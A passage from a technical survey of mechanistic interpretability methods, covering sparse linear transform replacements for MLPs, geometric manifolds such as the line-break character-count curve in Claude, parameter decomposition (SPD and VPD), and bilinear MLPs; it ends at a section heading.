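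On the middle layer of Haiku, MOLTs had a much lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and active units. The smallest MOLTs beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute, although Lindsey and colleagues say the largest transcoders may have performed worse because of poor tuning. On Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the Jacobians of MOLTs also matched the MLP's more closely than those of transcoders, whose match got worse as the transcoders got larger.

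However, comparing the methods by their number of active units favours MOLTs, because each transform can respond to changes in more directions than a transcoder feature can. Ten active transcoder features can respond to small changes in at most ten independent directions, while the matrices of ten transforms of rank 32 can respond in up to 320. The researchers give this as a reason for MOLTs' better Jacobians. It improves accuracy, but a reader who wants to know what the layer did on one token has to understand ten matrices instead of the ten vectors a transcoder would give.

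It was fairly easy to see when a transform was active (one responded to full stops, another to Spanish text), but harder to work out what it did. The researchers trained SAEs before and after the layer and looked for the pairs of features that each transform connected most strongly. The results were hard to interpret, probably because of interference between features. Attribution graphs for particular prompts were more successful, and in them some transforms performed computations the researchers could recognise. Others remained obscure, including transforms for words like "is" and "Assistant" that carried many of the connections. In one graph, a "France" transform connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, which adds little to what a reader could infer from the features alone. Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and many of its results as incomplete.

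### Full rank through a shared matrix

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed a similar method, the mixture of decoders, at about the same time. It keeps a layer of ordinary neurons $z$, as many as in the original MLP, and makes only the step from those neurons to the output sparse:

$$\mathrm{MxD}(x)=\sum_n a_n\,W_n^\top z,\qquad W_n=D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$$

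Only a few of the gates $a_n$ are nonzero on any token. All the matrices $W_n$ share the matrix $D$, and each has its own vector $c_n$, which rescales the coordinates of the output. Sharing $D$ makes the method practical. For GPT-2 small, it reduces the numbers needed for 21,490 matrices from about 51 billion per layer to about 19 million.

If $c_n$ contains no zeros, $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$, which can be as high as the rank of the original MLP's output matrix. A transcoder with $K$ active features can produce outputs only in a $K$-dimensional space (apart from a fixed offset), but a mixture of decoders doesn't have this restriction. Oldfield and colleagues tested mixtures of decoders on four models with up to 3 billion parameters. They gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than transcoders, with or without a skip matrix, and did about as well on tests of how specialised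 their units were.

The full rank helps accuracy much more than it helps explanation. Because every $W_n$ contains the same $D$, the sum simplifies to

$$\mathrm{MxD}(x)=\Big(\sum_n a_nc_n\Big)\odot\big(D^\top z\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The sparse part therefore only rescales the coordinates of a single dense output. It can't mix them, as a rotation by 72 degrees would, so any such mixing has to happen in $z$ and $D$, which are in use on every token and which the gates don't explain. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that their low-rank matrices have narrower and more interpretable roles, but they say the comparison needs more work.

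A third option is to build the gates into the model. *Sparsely Gated Tiny Linear Experts* (Schug, 2026) replaces each MLP with a large pool of linear neurons and selects a few of them for each token. The layer then applies a small linear map that depends on the selection, so describing it this way involves no approximation. Language models with this design, at sizes up to 4 billion parameters, performed competitively for the same compute. The evidence on interpretability comes from a much smaller model trained on short stories, where the neurons selected for "dog" resembled those selected for other animals.

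### Where the circles came from

Gated matrices can represent a rotation, but a researcher still has to work out which shape to look for. Researchers first found circles in small networks trained on modular addition, $(a+b) \bmod P$, in which the count returns to zero after $P-1$, much as hours do on a clock. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) summarises several studies, which found that the embeddings of the numbers lie close to a circle, with the number $n$ at the angle $2\pi n/P$. The output weights for the possible answers also lie close to a circle, at the same angles.

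Suppose the layers in between produce a vector in the plane of the second circle, at the angle $2\pi(a+b)/P$. Its dot product with the output weights for the answer $k$ is then proportional to

$$\cos\!\big(2\pi(a+b-k)/P\big)$$

which is largest when $k$ is the correct answer. The circles thus explain how the network can choose an answer once it has the combined angle. They leave open how it combines the two angles, and networks do so in different ways.

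Earlier researchers had named two such circuits "clock" and "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same procedure at a more abstract level. In a pizza network with $P=59$, the responses of one group of neurons repeated about every 3.93 numbers, so a neuron that responded strongly to $a$ also responded to $a+4$ and $a-4$. A single group can't identify the answer, but groups with different spacings can narrow it down together. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, any number from 0 to 14 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5.

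*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) makes the related claim that networks trained on modular addition tend to learn a common shape for their output scores, or linear projections of that shape. The paper covers only modular addition, which has a built-in circular structure, so a shared shape on this task is weak evidence that networks will learn a common geometry for ordinary language.

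### How Claude decides when to break a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) followed shapes through the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied text with a maximum line width, in which the model has to predict a line break if the next word won't fit. Tokens don't come with their lengths, so the model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the room left with the length of the next word. In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum.", needs ten.

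The model stores the character count along a twisting curve, something like a helix. The researchers found this curve, called a manifold, by averaging the states for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions contain 95% of the variance of these averages. A linear probe, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of the state's entries, recovered the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 even though the curve isn't straight.

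A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts similar and distant counts mostly distinct. On a straight line, 150 counts would either be too close together to distinguish or need some very long vectors, and normalisation would undo much of the benefit of length. Giving each count its own dimension would keep them distinct but take 150 dimensions.

To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six-dimensional part of the state. Predictions got much worse where a line break should come next but hardly changed elsewhere. They then changed the apparent count in the aluminum example by subtracting the average state for the true count and adding the average state for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they edited only the six dimensions.

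The model next detects that the line is nearly full. The states at line breaks contain a similar curve for the width of the line. An attention head multiplies the current state by one matrix and an earlier state by another, and gives the earlier position more weight if the dot product of the results is large. In certain heads, called boundary heads, the matrices rotate the curve for the count relative to the curve for the width. In a simplified version, both curves are circles with 2 degrees per character. A width of $k$ is at $2k$ degrees, and the head rotates a count of $i$ to $2i+10$ degrees. The two line up when $k=i+5$, so the head responds most strongly with five characters left, whether the line is 50 or 100 characters wide.

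The measurements fit this account. Before the head applied its matrices, the vectors for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterward, the best matches had a similarity close to 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

One head isn't enough because its response rises and then falls, so the first boundary head, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. The model uses about three heads in a layer, each with a different offset. The sum of their outputs forms a curve in two dimensions on which all the values are well separated.

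Late in the model, the number of characters remaining, $i$, and the length of the next word, $j$, lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The next word fits when $i-j\ge 0$, and this arrangement lets a flat boundary separate words that fit from words that don't. A classifier based on three dimensions of these averages had an AUC of 0.91 on real states, meaning it ranked a random line-break case above a random other case 91% of the time.

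Many attention heads together produce the count. The output of each head in the first layer lies close to a straight line, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added. The heads roughly multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by an average token length of about four characters, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

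The researchers also used the mechanism to make a successful prediction about unusual inputs. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in certain code files, where it marks a place to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Of 180 two-character strings they tested, most had only a moderate effect. The few that disrupted the line-break prediction were mostly related to code or delimiters.

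This is one of the most complete accounts of how a large model transforms its states from layer to layer, but it has large gaps. The researchers didn't work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words of more than one token. Attention heads perform nearly all the transformations they explain geometrically, and a head is linear once its attention weights are fixed. They left the MLPs out of the counting mechanism because the heads had four times as much effect on the count. So the study doesn't show that geometry can explain what an MLP adds.

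It also took a lot of work. The researchers first tried probes and patching without features, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. They then used features to find the curves.

### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in models that anyone can inspect, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. Models that were good at placing line breaks generally had smooth curves, and three dimensions captured 94–98% of the variance in their average states. GPT-2 was poor at the task and had a much less orderly curve. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-2 XL placed 19.7% of line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8% for the smaller Pythia-410M.

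The study is weaker evidence than the work on Claude because it includes no interventions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, which is close to the 150-character width of every line in the test. This period may reflect the test data and the projection more than any fixed property of the models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) cites a countdown task with similar circuitry, and tests whether training a model towards an idealised curve can improve its behaviour without showing the model the right outputs.

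### A circle of months that the addition ignores

A shape can be visible in a model's states even if the model doesn't compute with it. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months on a circle, and likewise the days of the week. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating August halfway around the circle.

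They located the addition by training a linear map to find the part of the state that holds each quantity and swapping that part between prompts. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the month or the number of months at the final token changed the answer as predicted more than 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, the success rate for swapping the month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping the result began to work. But a probe couldn't reliably find a circle for the resulting month at the final token until layers 22 to 25.

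The best evidence comes from swaps between different tasks. When the researchers patched the state for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time across months, weekdays and hours. For months, they did so about as often as the model normally answers correctly. Patching from months into addition gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both stand for September and would be the same point on a circle of months.

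The addition does use circles, but these repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, like the circle of digits above. Circles with longer periods, such as 20, distinguish 4 from 14. Feucht and colleagues found the directions for these circles using ordinary addition problems, then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. This shows that the directions affect the answer, but the researchers had to use a scaling factor of 10, which suggests that later layers also depend on other information. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP, carry out the addition. They fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the plane of its own circle. In this case, the geometry describes part of an MLP's update and connects it to particular neurons.

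Periodic patterns can also appear without revealing anything useful. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, looked for periods in the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. Every model they examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and so did a table of how often each number occurs in the training text.

They then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 for the remainder after division by 10. An LSTM, an older kind of network, stayed at chance despite having a larger peak at period 10. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary for such a classifier to work but not sufficient. For example, suppose each number $n=2m+r$, with $r$ equal to 0 or 1, has the one-dimensional embedding $m+r$. The embeddings of odd numbers are then larger than those of even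 numbers by 1 on average, which produces a peak at period 2. But 1 and 2 both have the embedding 1, and 3 and 4 both have the embedding 2, so no classifier can separate odd from even.

### Steering along a curve

Other experiments show that some curves do affect behaviour. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They fitted one curve through the average state for each answer at layer 28 and another through the model's average output probabilities. They then moved the state from one answer to another, either along the first curve or in a straight line.

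Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday changed the model's answer to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Steering along the straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. For weekdays, the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs by a total of 0.34 when steering followed the curve and 0.93 when it followed the line. Over all four tasks, steering along the curve reduced this deviation by a factor of 2.8 on average. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that steering in a straight line pushes a model's predictions away from the intended ones.

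The orderly sequence is not very surprising. The curve was fitted through the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday, so a path along it has to pass close to both, and those states should produce "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". A reverse experiment is more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path through the normal outputs and searched for states that would produce it, without requiring those states to lie on the curve. For weekdays, the states they found followed the curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was much looser, with figures of 0.47 and 0.24.

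These results are compatible with the finding that the circle of months plays no part in the addition. The steering took place at layer 28, after the model had converted the sum back into a month or a day. The steering result shows that the final layers depend on where a state lies on the curve, but not that earlier layers found the answer by moving along it. The two papers share many authors, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire.

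### Curves made of features

A dictionary of features may correctly describe a curve that a model uses. In Haiku, ten features cover the whole range of character counts, and each is active over part of it, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Two or three are active at once, and their strengths show where the count lies between them. Reconstructing the states from these ten features gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object.

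The two descriptions differ more for the update. The feature description explains a boundary head with a table of how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature, while the curve description uses one twist and an offset. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the feature description a "complexity tax". The table is accurate, but the curve description is shorter and shows why the head works at any line width.

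Sparse autoencoders often divide curves less neatly than in Haiku. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Ideally, a small fixed group of features would reconstruct a whole curve. A circle lies in a plane, so a few features that are active all the way round could be enough. All five kinds instead spread each curve over many overlapping features. For the curve of years, these include some that respond to the last digit and others that respond to the decade.

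This affects any method that interprets features one at a time. If a feature covers a short stretch of a curve, adding it to a state can push the state off the curve instead of along it. Retraining may also divide the curve at different places, which would make the features look unstable even though the curve is the same. The features' directions also don't show which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity failed to group the features of one curve, while statistics on which features are active together did much better.

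The choice between features and curves is partly practical. To fit a curve for character counts, the researchers had to know that the count mattered and be able to label every token with it. Few concepts are that easy to measure. Bhalla and colleagues used their statistics to recover known structures for temperature and colour without labels, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But many features respond to a mixture of things, which muddles the statistics, and the researchers call the method a workaround. They also say the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has established that real states satisfy the mathematical definition.

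## Decomposing the weights that carry out the update

Features and curves describe the states that enter and leave a layer, but not how the layer's weights turn one into the other. Transcoders and mixtures of transforms replace the layer with a function of a different form, so they don't show what the layer's own weights do either.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore split the weights themselves into parts that add up to the original weights, an approach called parameter decomposition. Any selection of the parts adds up to a possible set of weights for the same network, so the explanation keeps the model's own neurons, attention heads and nonlinearities. Someone who understands a part can also edit it directly in the model. The approach relies on the network using different weights for different inputs. That is plausible, because the weights of an inactive ReLU neuron have no effect, and a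 matrix's output does not depend on any part of the state at right angles to the matrix's rows.

### More pieces than dimensions

The current methods write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_i u_iv_i^\top$$

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the input with $v_i$ and outputs $u_i$ multiplied by the result. The singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, but it gives at most as many pieces as the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions, which may be too few if the state stores features in superposition.

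For example, suppose a two-dimensional state stores three features, only one of which is active at a time. Their directions are $f_1=(1,0)$, $f_2=(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and $f_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. The next matrix has these directions as its rows and feeds three ReLU neurons:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-0.5&0.87\\-0.5&-0.87\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $f_1$, the neurons receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so they output 1, 0 and 0. Each neuron detects one feature, so the natural split has three subcomponents, each of which reads one feature and writes to one neuron. When the input is $f_1$, the other two subcomponents only push their neurons below zero. We can remove either or both, fully or partly, without changing the output.

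We could also split $W$ into two pieces, one for each coordinate of the state, as a singular value decomposition does. The correct output for $f_2$ is (0, 1, 0). Without the second piece the neurons output (0, 0.25, 0.25), and without the first they output (0, 0.75, 0), so $f_2$ needs both pieces. $f_3$ also needs both. No split into two pieces gives the correct output for all three features using only one piece for each feature.

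In this example we knew the features in advance. In a real model, the method has to find both the subcomponents and the inputs that need them.

### Attribution-based and stochastic decomposition

Braun and colleagues introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. It used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered for an input, kept the $k$ components with the highest estimates, and trained them to reproduce the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with it. First, every component was as large as the whole network, so memory ran out quickly. Second, the method worked only for a narrow range of settings, and the researcher had to choose $k$ in advance. Third, gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

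Their replacement uses rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory, and tests importance by removal. A small trained network predicts a causal importance $\gamma_i$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. The original matrix is then replaced with

$$W'=\sum_i k_i\,u_iv_i^\top,\qquad k_i=\gamma_i+(1-\gamma_i)\,r_i$$

where $k_i$ is the fraction of the subcomponent that stays in, and $r_i$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays in completely. One with importance 0 can stay in by any amount, and one with importance 0.4 keeps at least 40% of its strength. The network should give about the same output for every choice of the $r_i$.

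Nobody can check every choice of the $r_i$, so training draws them at random at each step and penalises any change in the output. A second penalty, on $\sum_i\gamma_i^p$, keeps the method from marking everything as important. The researchers tested this on small networks with known mechanisms, including two that had been too hard for the attribution-based method.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended the method to transformers. The original importance predictor processed one subcomponent at one position at a time, so in a text that mentions a river bank and then a bank manager, it might have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance. They added a small attention network so that importance could depend on the surrounding text.

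They then decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and Tiger Woods playing golf. Only 96 subcomponents were active. In the first MLP, two were specific to "obe" and "Bryant", and one was specific to "Woods". Suppressing the subcomponent directions for one athlete in the original weights made the model much less likely to name his sport, with little effect on the other sentence. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had removed only the association from athlete to sport.

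Two sentences are very little data for decomposing a whole model. The model doesn't use most of its weights on them, and training could turn those weights into a circuit that the original model doesn't have. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time. The suppression test is more convincing than the decomposition because it changed the original model.

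### Why random removal is not enough

A random test rarely finds the most harmful combination. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each change some output by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards, so their effects cancel. If we keep a random fraction of each, the output typically moves by about 0.3. If we remove every subcomponent that pushes upwards and keep the rest, the output moves by 5.

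In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for such combinations. In their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), an optimiser adjusts the $r_i$ to do as much damage as possible, while training adjusts the subcomponents and importances to limit that damage. When they trained without this search, an adversary could find removals that made the reconstruction worse than random. VPD enforces four requirements with five loss terms.

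| Requirement | Meaning | Loss terms |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter faithfulness | The parts add up to the original weights | The squared size of the remainder, $W-\sum_iu_iv_i^\top$ |
| Minimality | Each input needs few parts | The sum of $\gamma_i^p$ |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Removing any combination of unimportant parts leaves the output unchanged | The KL divergence from the original predictions after random removals, and the same after adversarial removals |
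| Simplicity | Each part does as little as possible | An extra penalty on parts that are often important |

The remainder counts as a part with importance 0, so the adversary can remove it too. As $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, the minimality penalty depends less on how large the importances are and more on how many are above zero.

The simplicity penalty is necessary because even a rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs. It might do one when the input points along $v_i$ and another when the input points the opposite way, and the researchers saw signs of this. If $s_i$ is the sum of $\gamma_i^p$ over a batch of text, the extra penalty is proportional to

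$$\sum_i s_i\log_2(1+s_i)$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 on eight tokens contributes 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4, to the extra penalty. Two subcomponents that each have importance 1 on four tokens contribute about 18.6 in total. The minimality penalty is 8 in both cases, so only the extra penalty encourages the split.

An unlimited adversary would make the test too strict, because it could exploit harmless noise from other circuits. When evaluating a decomposition, the researchers therefore restrict the adversary to one set of removals for a whole batch of text. During training, the removals carry over from batch to batch, with only three small adjustments each time. Both restrictions steer the adversary toward flaws that recur across many inputs.

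### How much of the model the subcomponents recover

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained themselves. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention blocks and MLPs. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average token needed 205 of them, or eight to nine per matrix.

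The table shows the model's loss when it runs on different selections of subcomponents, always without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important subcomponents in full, random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
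| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Using only the subcomponents that VPD marks as important, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its training compute. The selection therefore keeps most of the basic ability but loses much of what the model learned later in training.

The decomposition also falls well short of its strictest requirement. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 25.3 after 160 steps, and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents clearly matter a great deal. The researchers think they can improve this.

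### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers also replaced all four MLPs with transcoders and compared the resulting increase in loss with VPD's. VPD increased the loss less than both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders at the same sparsity, whether sparsity was measured by active units per matrix, active units per MLP or active parameters. But VPD was trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained in the usual way, on each MLP's output.

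Transcoders trained on the final predictions removed this advantage but revealed another problem. When all the MLPs are replaced at once, each transcoder can receive either the state from an unmodified run or a state that already contains errors from transcoders in earlier layers.

| Method | Loss increase on unmodified states | Loss increase on states with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on unmodified states | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
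| Transcoders trained on states with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders did best on the kind of state they had trained on and failed on the other. They had learned to compensate for one another's errors rather than each copying its MLP faithfully. Faithful copies would have performed about equally well on both kinds of state.

VPD's stability is an advantage, but some of it probably comes from the training procedure. The random removals in VPD's training expose its subcomponents to many kinds of error, while each set of transcoders trained on only one kind of state. Training transcoders on a mixture of states would be a fairer test. VPD also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for each set of transcoders.

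VPD's features were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary transcoders. In one test, a language model had to pick out the one text that didn't activate a unit from among several that did. The two methods scored about the same, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

### Splitting and reproducibility

When a transcoder has more features available, it often splits a broad feature into several narrow ones. This didn't happen with VPD. The researchers trained versions with half, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, and each version had between 6,500 and 7,000 that were active at least once per million tokens. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of active features grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

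The removal test explains the difference. Suppose a decomposition replaced one mechanism with two full-strength copies and marked each as important on half of the inputs. If the unimportant copy were always removed, the output would be correct. But VPD also has to give the right output when the unimportant copy stays in, and then the output would be twice as large as it should be.

The number of subcomponents is stable, but the subcomponents themselves are less so. The researchers repeated the decomposition with different random starting values and matched each vector to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the output vectors $u_i$ and 0.52 for the input vectors $v_i$. For whole subcomponents it was 0.28, although unrelated ones would score close to zero. Ordinary single-layer transcoders scored 0.81. Transcoders trained on the final predictions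 scored about the same as VPD or slightly lower, so the training objective may partly explain VPD's lower stability.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, there is a weaker case for calling any particular subcomponent one of the model's mechanisms. If two decompositions divide the weights differently but both pass every test, we can't use the tests to choose which one belongs in an explanation.

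### How the model closes an angle bracket

The most detailed MLP example uses a prompt made up of an opening angle bracket, "u", a comma and "v". The model gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. The two largest positive influences on this prediction come from subcomponents in the output matrices of the third and fourth MLPs.

Removing the subcomponent in the fourth MLP lowers the probability to 0.158, and removing the one in the third lowers it to 0.243. Removing both lowers it to 0.046, and the model then gives more probability to other symbols, such as a closing round bracket. The model still seems to represent that something needs closing, so the two subcomponents mainly help select the right kind of bracket. They also work partly in sequence, because the one in the third MLP influences subcomponents that feed into the one in the fourth.

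To find everything involved in the prediction, the researchers searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve it. When they removed everything outside the set, 14 subcomponents were enough, but that set failed completely under adversarial removal. They needed 158 to preserve the prediction under adversarial removal as well.

They found the same pattern when the model predicted "her" after "The princess lost". Six subcomponents gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. But an adversary that could put back or partly remove the other subcomponents reduced that probability to less than 0.0005. The six are enough to produce the word, but they leave out the parts of the model that favour other words and the parts that counteract them. The usual test of a circuit also removes everything outside it at once, so Bushnaq and colleagues expect many published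 circuits to have this problem.

The larger set may include too many subcomponents. With only one prompt, the researchers couldn't make the adversary use the same removals on many texts, so it may have exploited noise. They reduced this risk by letting the adversary control only subcomponents already active on the prompt. For the princess prompt, the larger set had 150 subcomponents, and the number that play a meaningful role is probably between six and 150.

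### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent really does what its description says, changing its output vector should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They found a subcomponent in the third MLP's output matrix that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but not on colons elsewhere. They changed the matrix so that this subcomponent would make the model complete every emoticon with "o", for a surprised face:

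$$W'=W-(u_i+\alpha\,\hat o)\,v_i^\top$$

The new output vector is $-\alpha\hat o$, where $\hat o$ is the direction that raises the score of "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because the input's dot product with $v_i$ is negative when this subcomponent is active, so the two negatives cancel.

The edit worked, which is good evidence that the researchers had correctly identified when the subcomponent is active. They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small low-rank addition to a matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both. The researchers also chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal with nothing else. The experiment therefore shows that such edits are possible, but not that they are better than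 ordinary training.

### What happens at the neurons

VPD splits an MLP's input and output matrices into subcomponents, but the nonlinear neurons between the matrices remain. Suppose one subcomponent of the input matrix adds 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another subtracts 3. The first alone makes the neuron output 2, but both together make it output 0. So the first has no fixed effect on the subcomponents of the output matrix. We know exactly how the subcomponents interact, since the neurons are the model's own, but we don't have a shorter description of that interaction.

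These interactions may be simpler than the number of neurons suggests. If an MLP holds two unrelated circuits, training should discourage them from interfering with each other. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly measured how often two subcomponents have large effects on the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs interacted much less than a subcomponent interacts with itself. The exceptions were mostly groups of related subcomponents and a few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the others. The second layer had many more strong interactions than the other layers, and the researchers suspect that its decomposition is partly faulty. The measure also doesn't account for whether an interaction affects the model's output, so the results are only weak evidence that a simple explanation exists.

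Another difficulty is that VPD predicts the importances with an eight-layer transformer that nobody has interpreted. This transformer takes activations from throughout the model as input. Based on its listed dimensions, it has more than 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps explain. We can use its predictions to identify which subcomponents matter on an input, but they don't explain why those subcomponents matter.

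The compute required may also limit the method. Llama 3.1 8B, a common test model in transcoder research, has more than 100 times as many parameters as the model here. Larger models will probably need a larger importance network, and deeper ones may need a longer adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing only the parts of a model that matter for a chosen kind of text, which could take much less compute.

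### Removing the nonlinearity from the neurons

Another option is to build the MLP so that its neurons are easier to analyse. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, start from the gated MLP and remove the activation function from its gate:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=P\big((Wx)\odot(Zx)\big)$$

Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input, and the matrix $P$ combines the results. Multiplication is still nonlinear, so the layer can respond to combinations of features. But for any chosen output direction $d$, we can now write the whole layer as

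$$d\cdot\mathrm{MLP}(x)=x^\top Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2$$

The matrix $Q$ comes directly from the weights and shows how each pair of input coordinates contributes. We can make $Q$ symmetric without changing the result, because $x^\top Qx$ and $x^\top Q^\top x$ are equal. A symmetric matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors $e_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Each eigenvector contributes to the output independently of the others.

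For example, suppose the layer computes $xy$. The matrix and the eigenvector form are then

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad xy=\frac{(x+y)^2}{4}-\frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

The Jacobian would give a different slope at every input, but this formula holds for all of them.

Pearce and colleagues tried the method on small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, they used the output direction of each digit and displayed the eigenvectors as images. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the lower part. Keeping only a few eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The most important eigenvector was similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8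 to 0.9.

The eigenvectors also revealed overfitting. In networks trained without measures to prevent it, some eigenvectors concentrated on a few pixels near the edge of the image. Adding noise to the training images produced clearer shapes. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the same idea, also found that noise and a penalty on large weights made the features easier to interpret.

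To test the method on a problem with a known answer, the researchers used a task from an interpretability challenge. The network has to answer "true" if an image resembles a certain picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. The analysis gave one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed this similarity. One eigenvector can cover both cases because $(e_i\cdot x)^2$ is the same for a pattern and its opposite. An earlier solution needed several methods and access to the data, but it explained the network in the challenge, and the eigenvector method doesn't work on that network's architecture.

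In language models, a researcher can express $Q$ in terms of SAE features, so that each entry shows how a pair of input features affects an output feature. Pearce and colleagues found a small circuit in which "not" reverses the sentiment of the predicted next word. A few eigenvectors approximated many output features well. However, the features come from SAEs, so the account is limited by the quality of the SAEs.

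Using bilinear MLPs reduces accuracy only slightly. Earlier work had found that they do better than ReLU MLPs in language models and slightly worse than gated MLPs with SiLU. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear MLPs reach the same loss as gated MLPs with SiLU when trained for the same time, and a marginally higher loss when trained on the same amount of data.

The simple formula applies only to one layer and one output direction at a time. Without normalisation, two bilinear layers in a row compute a polynomial of degree four, and ten can reach degree 1,024. Eigenvectors don't simplify those higher-order terms, so we still need to explain how the layers of a deep model combine. The method also can't explain existing models, because their developers trained them with other activation functions.

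### Training with mostly zero weights

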